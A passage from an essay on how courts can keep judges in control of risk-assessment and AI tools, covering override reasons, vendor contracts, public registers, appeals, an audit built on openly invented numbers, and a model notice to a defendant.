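The argument for requiring written reasons is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate, and reasons for following the tool have been studied even less. The main drawback is the time required. A hypothetical judge who hears 40 bail cases a day and spends one minute explaining each decision would need another 40 minutes, and she would probably start pasting in a standard sentence.

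A court could instead have the software prompt the judge for reasons after the decision in a randomly selected tenth of cases. The prompt could ask for one fact that the tool does not use and how it affected the decision. An acceptable answer would be "his sister will drive him to court, so I discounted the missed hearing", but not "I considered the score and all the circumstances".

### Scores without a recommended action

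The change in Kentucky's law suggests that a recommendation can influence a judge beyond the information in the score. Without a recommendation, the judge must decide for herself what a score of 5 should lead to, and nobody can later accuse her of rejecting official advice to detain someone.

A score shown without a recommendation still directs attention to risk. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and other people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk assessment. They can do this without realizing it. A score of 5 out of 6 also looks like a warning, even without a recommendation to detain.

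Removing the recommendation has a drawback when the recommendation is lenient. Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to release more low-risk defendants without requiring money, and a score alone would have done less to achieve that. Judges might also set their own cut-offs, so that a score of 4 leads to release in one courtroom and cash bail in the next. Whether removing the recommendation is worthwhile depends partly on who wrote it. A release policy that elected legislators debated is a more legitimate influence on judges than a cut-off that a company chose.

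### No penalties for overrides

A judge is not in control if she can lose a promotion for departing from the tool. Courts can stop their own managers from ranking judges by how often they follow the tool and from requiring a supervisor's approval to override it, but they can't stop voters or reporters from blaming a judge for an override. This is one reason to also use scores that come without a recommendation.

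Protecting judges' overrides also protects the bad ones. Green suggests tracking overrides, because a court that never looked at them would miss racial disparities like those in Kentucky. To avoid intimidating judges, independent researchers could analyze the records, publish results for the whole court, and give each judge her own figures privately. The protection can't be absolute, because if a judge's figures show clear discrimination, somebody with authority over her has to learn of it.

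Some regulators have treated very frequent agreement with a tool's recommendations as a sign that decisions are effectively automated. Such agreement is a reasonable ground for an investigation, but a target rate of disagreement would be a poor safeguard, because a judge who had to override one recommendation in ten might reject sound ones to meet the quota.

### Choosing the tool and controlling the vendor

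An individual judge can't detect when a company changes its model or prevent a tool meant for civil motions from being used in murder cases, so the court has to control changes to tools and where they are used. Under the Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers*, the court considers confidentiality and other risks before approving a tool for use in cases. Arizona's courts make finer distinctions, keeping separate lists of generative AI tools approved for all purposes, for public material only, and for testing only, as well as a list of prohibited tools.

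The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation*, which includes Arizona's lists, also discusses who should choose AI tools. The UN Special Rapporteur on judicial independence recommends that judges decide whether to use AI and which tools to use. In Victoria, a working group of 17 people coordinates AI projects across the courts. Most members work in technology or business roles, and one is a tribunal member. A committee chaired by the Chief Justice used to advise on technology, but it closed in 2024 for lack of money. The commission wants a new committee with judges from every court, and time away from hearings for the judges who lead the work.

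The commission also advises courts to test outside suppliers' products, find out about their training data and limitations, and settle who controls the data. Courts should avoid a tool if trade secrets would prevent them from giving an understandable explanation of a decision, which would probably rule out COMPAS as it stood in *Loomis*.

A contract could go further by forbidding the vendor to change the model without notice and letting the court run every new version on the same set of old cases before judges use it. It could also require a fresh approval for each new type of case. These terms would cost money and leave courts with fewer products to choose from. There seems to be no research on whether court approval leads to better decisions. Approval also does nothing to stop a judge from relying too heavily on an approved tool.

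### Public registers and assurance frameworks

Outsiders can't test or question a tool they don't know about. The Victorian Law Reform Commission has proposed an inventory of the AI tools used in the state's courts. It wants the courts to update the inventory every year and include even low-risk tools such as transcription software, because it thinks public trust depends on openness while the technology is new. Connecticut's courts already publish an annual inventory, but they leave out minor features such as autocomplete in email. Both kinds of inventory take work to maintain, since an ordinary software update can add AI to a program the court has used for years.

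The Federal Court of Australia's *AI Transparency Statement* (2026) shows how little a public statement can reveal. It covers the organization that provides corporate services to Australia's main federal courts, which allows generative AI for office productivity and uses other AI tools to code and test software. The statement names no products, and it expressly excludes any use of AI by the courts in deciding cases, so a parent in a custody dispute could not learn from it whether judges have an AI tool. The exclusion may reflect respect for judicial independence, but nothing prevents the judges from publishing their own statement.

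A more useful register would list each tool's version, its purpose, who may use it, any test results, and the date of the last change. A lawyer could then ask whether the judge had used the tool in a particular case, and a researcher could ask for data.

An assurance framework applies before the court buys or builds a tool. In Victoria's proposal, staff would answer questions about the planned tool, such as whether it could influence judicial independence, whether anyone would be clearly responsible for its output, and whether the court could explain how it works. Each risk identified would need a rating for likelihood and consequence. A medium or high rating would trigger a fuller assessment and consultation with the people the tool is likely to affect.

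The sample questions are sensible, but none covers whether judges would notice a wrong output. Green would make judges' ability to do so a condition of using the tool. A court could test this cheaply by giving a dozen judges practice files containing some wrong scores or summaries and counting how many mistakes they catch.

The proposal also leaves courts to assess their own projects, without the public approval that Green wants. Representatives of the Judicial College of Victoria told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that a duty to consult could threaten the courts' independence. That is a fair objection to letting politicians veto a judge's research tool, but a weaker reason to keep the completed assessment secret, because a court could publish it with the test results and still make its own choice. Even this would be voluntary, since *VLRC recommends guidelines for the safe use of AI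 in Victoria's courts* confirms that the commission did not propose legislation.

### Correction and appeal

An appeal can correct a mistake in one person's case, which a register or audit does not do. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's summary, the draft UNESCO guidelines would let parties challenge decisions that judges make with the support of AI.

Appeals are slow, and they rely on the injured person to find the problem. If a judge sets $500 bail that a defendant can't pay because a database lists someone else's conviction under her name, she may spend weeks in jail before an appeal court reads the file. She needs a faster remedy, such as a right to have staff correct the record, recalculate the score and bring her back before a judge within two days. This would require some extra hearings, but checking nine answers against the records should not take long.

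For longer cases, the court should keep the output, the version of the tool and the judge's first view until the time for appeal has passed. The first view could be especially valuable. In *Loomis*, a time-stamped note that the judge had already ruled out probation would have been much better evidence than his later explanation. If he had written "probation" instead, he would have had to explain what changed his mind.

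To protect private deliberation, an appeal judge could inspect the note in confidence, and only when a party has shown some reason to think the tool affected the decision. Even so, judges might write more cautious first views if they know someone may read them.

### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a court uses a tool that recommends release or detention, and an auditor examines 1,000 cases. The numbers in this example are invented.

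The judge's final decision matched the tool's recommendation in 900 cases, an adherence rate of 90%. The auditor applies the tool's rule to cases from the year before the tool was introduced and finds that judges' decisions already matched it 85% of the time. Agreement has therefore risen by only five percentage points, so the adherence rate alone could exaggerate how much judges rely on the tool. If nothing else had changed, judges would be giving way in about a third of the cases in which they would otherwise have disagreed (5 out of 15).

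Other things may well have changed, such as the law, the judges or the mix of defendants. The court also recorded first views, which allow a closer look:

| Judge's first view | Final decision matched the tool | Final decision differed from the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the tool | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Different from the tool | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

When judges' first view differed from the tool's answer, they switched to the tool's answer in 120 of 200 cases, or 60%. That is nearly twice the share suggested by the comparison with the previous year. First views matched the tool in 80% of cases, compared with 85% of decisions before judges had the tool. The new cases may be harder, or judges may be entering their first views carelessly because they know they will see the tool's score afterwards.

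The 60% figure shows that judges often changed their minds after seeing the output, but not that the output was the reason. They may also have heard from the defense lawyer in between. To measure the output's effect, the court could withhold it in a random group of cases. If judges in that group still switched in 20% of similar disagreements, the tool would account for about 80 of the 120 changes.

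The figure also does not show whether the changes were mistakes, since a score may have alerted the judge to a missed hearing she had overlooked. The auditor could check the records behind those 120 scores. If 15 of them counted a charge that prosecutors had dropped, and the judges had switched to detention without noticing, the court would have a serious problem.

The auditor then compares decisions on either side of the tool's cut-off. The tool scores people from 0 to 100 and recommends detention at 60 or above. Judges detained 30% of people just below the cut-off and 45% of those just above it. People who score 59 and 60 should be almost alike, so the jump of 15 percentage points suggests that the recommendation changed about 15 in every 100 decisions near the cut-off. If judges were using the score only as information about risk, the detention rate should rise more gradually.

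The jump is not evidence about people who score 20 or 95. It could also have another cause, such as prosecutors always asking for detention at 60. With 100 people on each side of the line, the true jump could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. The method would also work poorly for the PSA's six-point scale, because people with neighboring scores can have noticeably different records.

The 90% adherence rate does not measure how often the tool changed judges' decisions. In one court, judges might reach the tool's answer on their own in 90% of cases and never change their minds in the rest. In another, they might reach it on their own in 50% of cases and defer to the tool in a further 40%. Both courts would report 90% adherence. A low rate would not prove that judges are in control either, because the tool's number can anchor even judges who depart from it.

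Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree with the prison risk tool RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, and that only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. It is hard to tell from these figures whether officials defer too much to the tool, because many of the agreements may have concerned low-risk inmates whom almost anyone would have rated the same way.

The audit depends on judges giving their first views honestly, and a small court may need years to collect 1,000 cases. The court should also separate the results by judge and repeat the audit whenever the tool or its cut-off changes, since Raji and Liu argue that judges' willingness to follow a tool can change too.

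### A model notice to a party

The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommends notifying people when a decision that AI made or "materially influenced" significantly affects their rights. A judge may not know whether a tool influenced her, so it would be simpler to send a notice whenever a tool has scored a party, assessed the evidence or drafted part of the ruling.

The notice below is for the hypothetical woman arrested for shoplifting, in a county that uses the grid from Dane County's trial. Staff would give her the first two paragraphs and the scoring sheet before the hearing. The judge would add the third paragraph when making the order.

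> **A software tool was part of your case**
>
> Court staff used the Public Safety Assessment to estimate how likely you are to miss court or be arrested again. It uses your age and facts from official records. The judge, not the tool, decides whether you go home. You scored 4 out of 6 for missing court and 5 out of 6 for a new arrest. The tool did not flag you for violence. This county's policy recommends cash bail for these scores. The next page lists the facts staff used and the points for each. Please check them now, and tell your lawyer or the judge if anything is wrong. The judge recorded a first view before seeing your scores. After seeing them and hearing from both sides, the judge [followed / did not follow] the recommendation because [reason]. If you find a mistake later, call the clerk at [number]. You can ask for a new score and a new hearing within two working days. This is free,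 and you do not need a lawyer. You can also appeal by [date], whether or not you ask for a new score.

For generative AI, the second paragraph might instead read: "The judge's staff used [tool and version] to summarize the 14 witness statements. The summary is on the next page. The judge also read the full statements of [names]." The last sentence matters most, because the party can see from it which statements the judge knows only from the summary. If the main witness is not named, the party's lawyer can ask the judge to read that witness's full statement before ruling.
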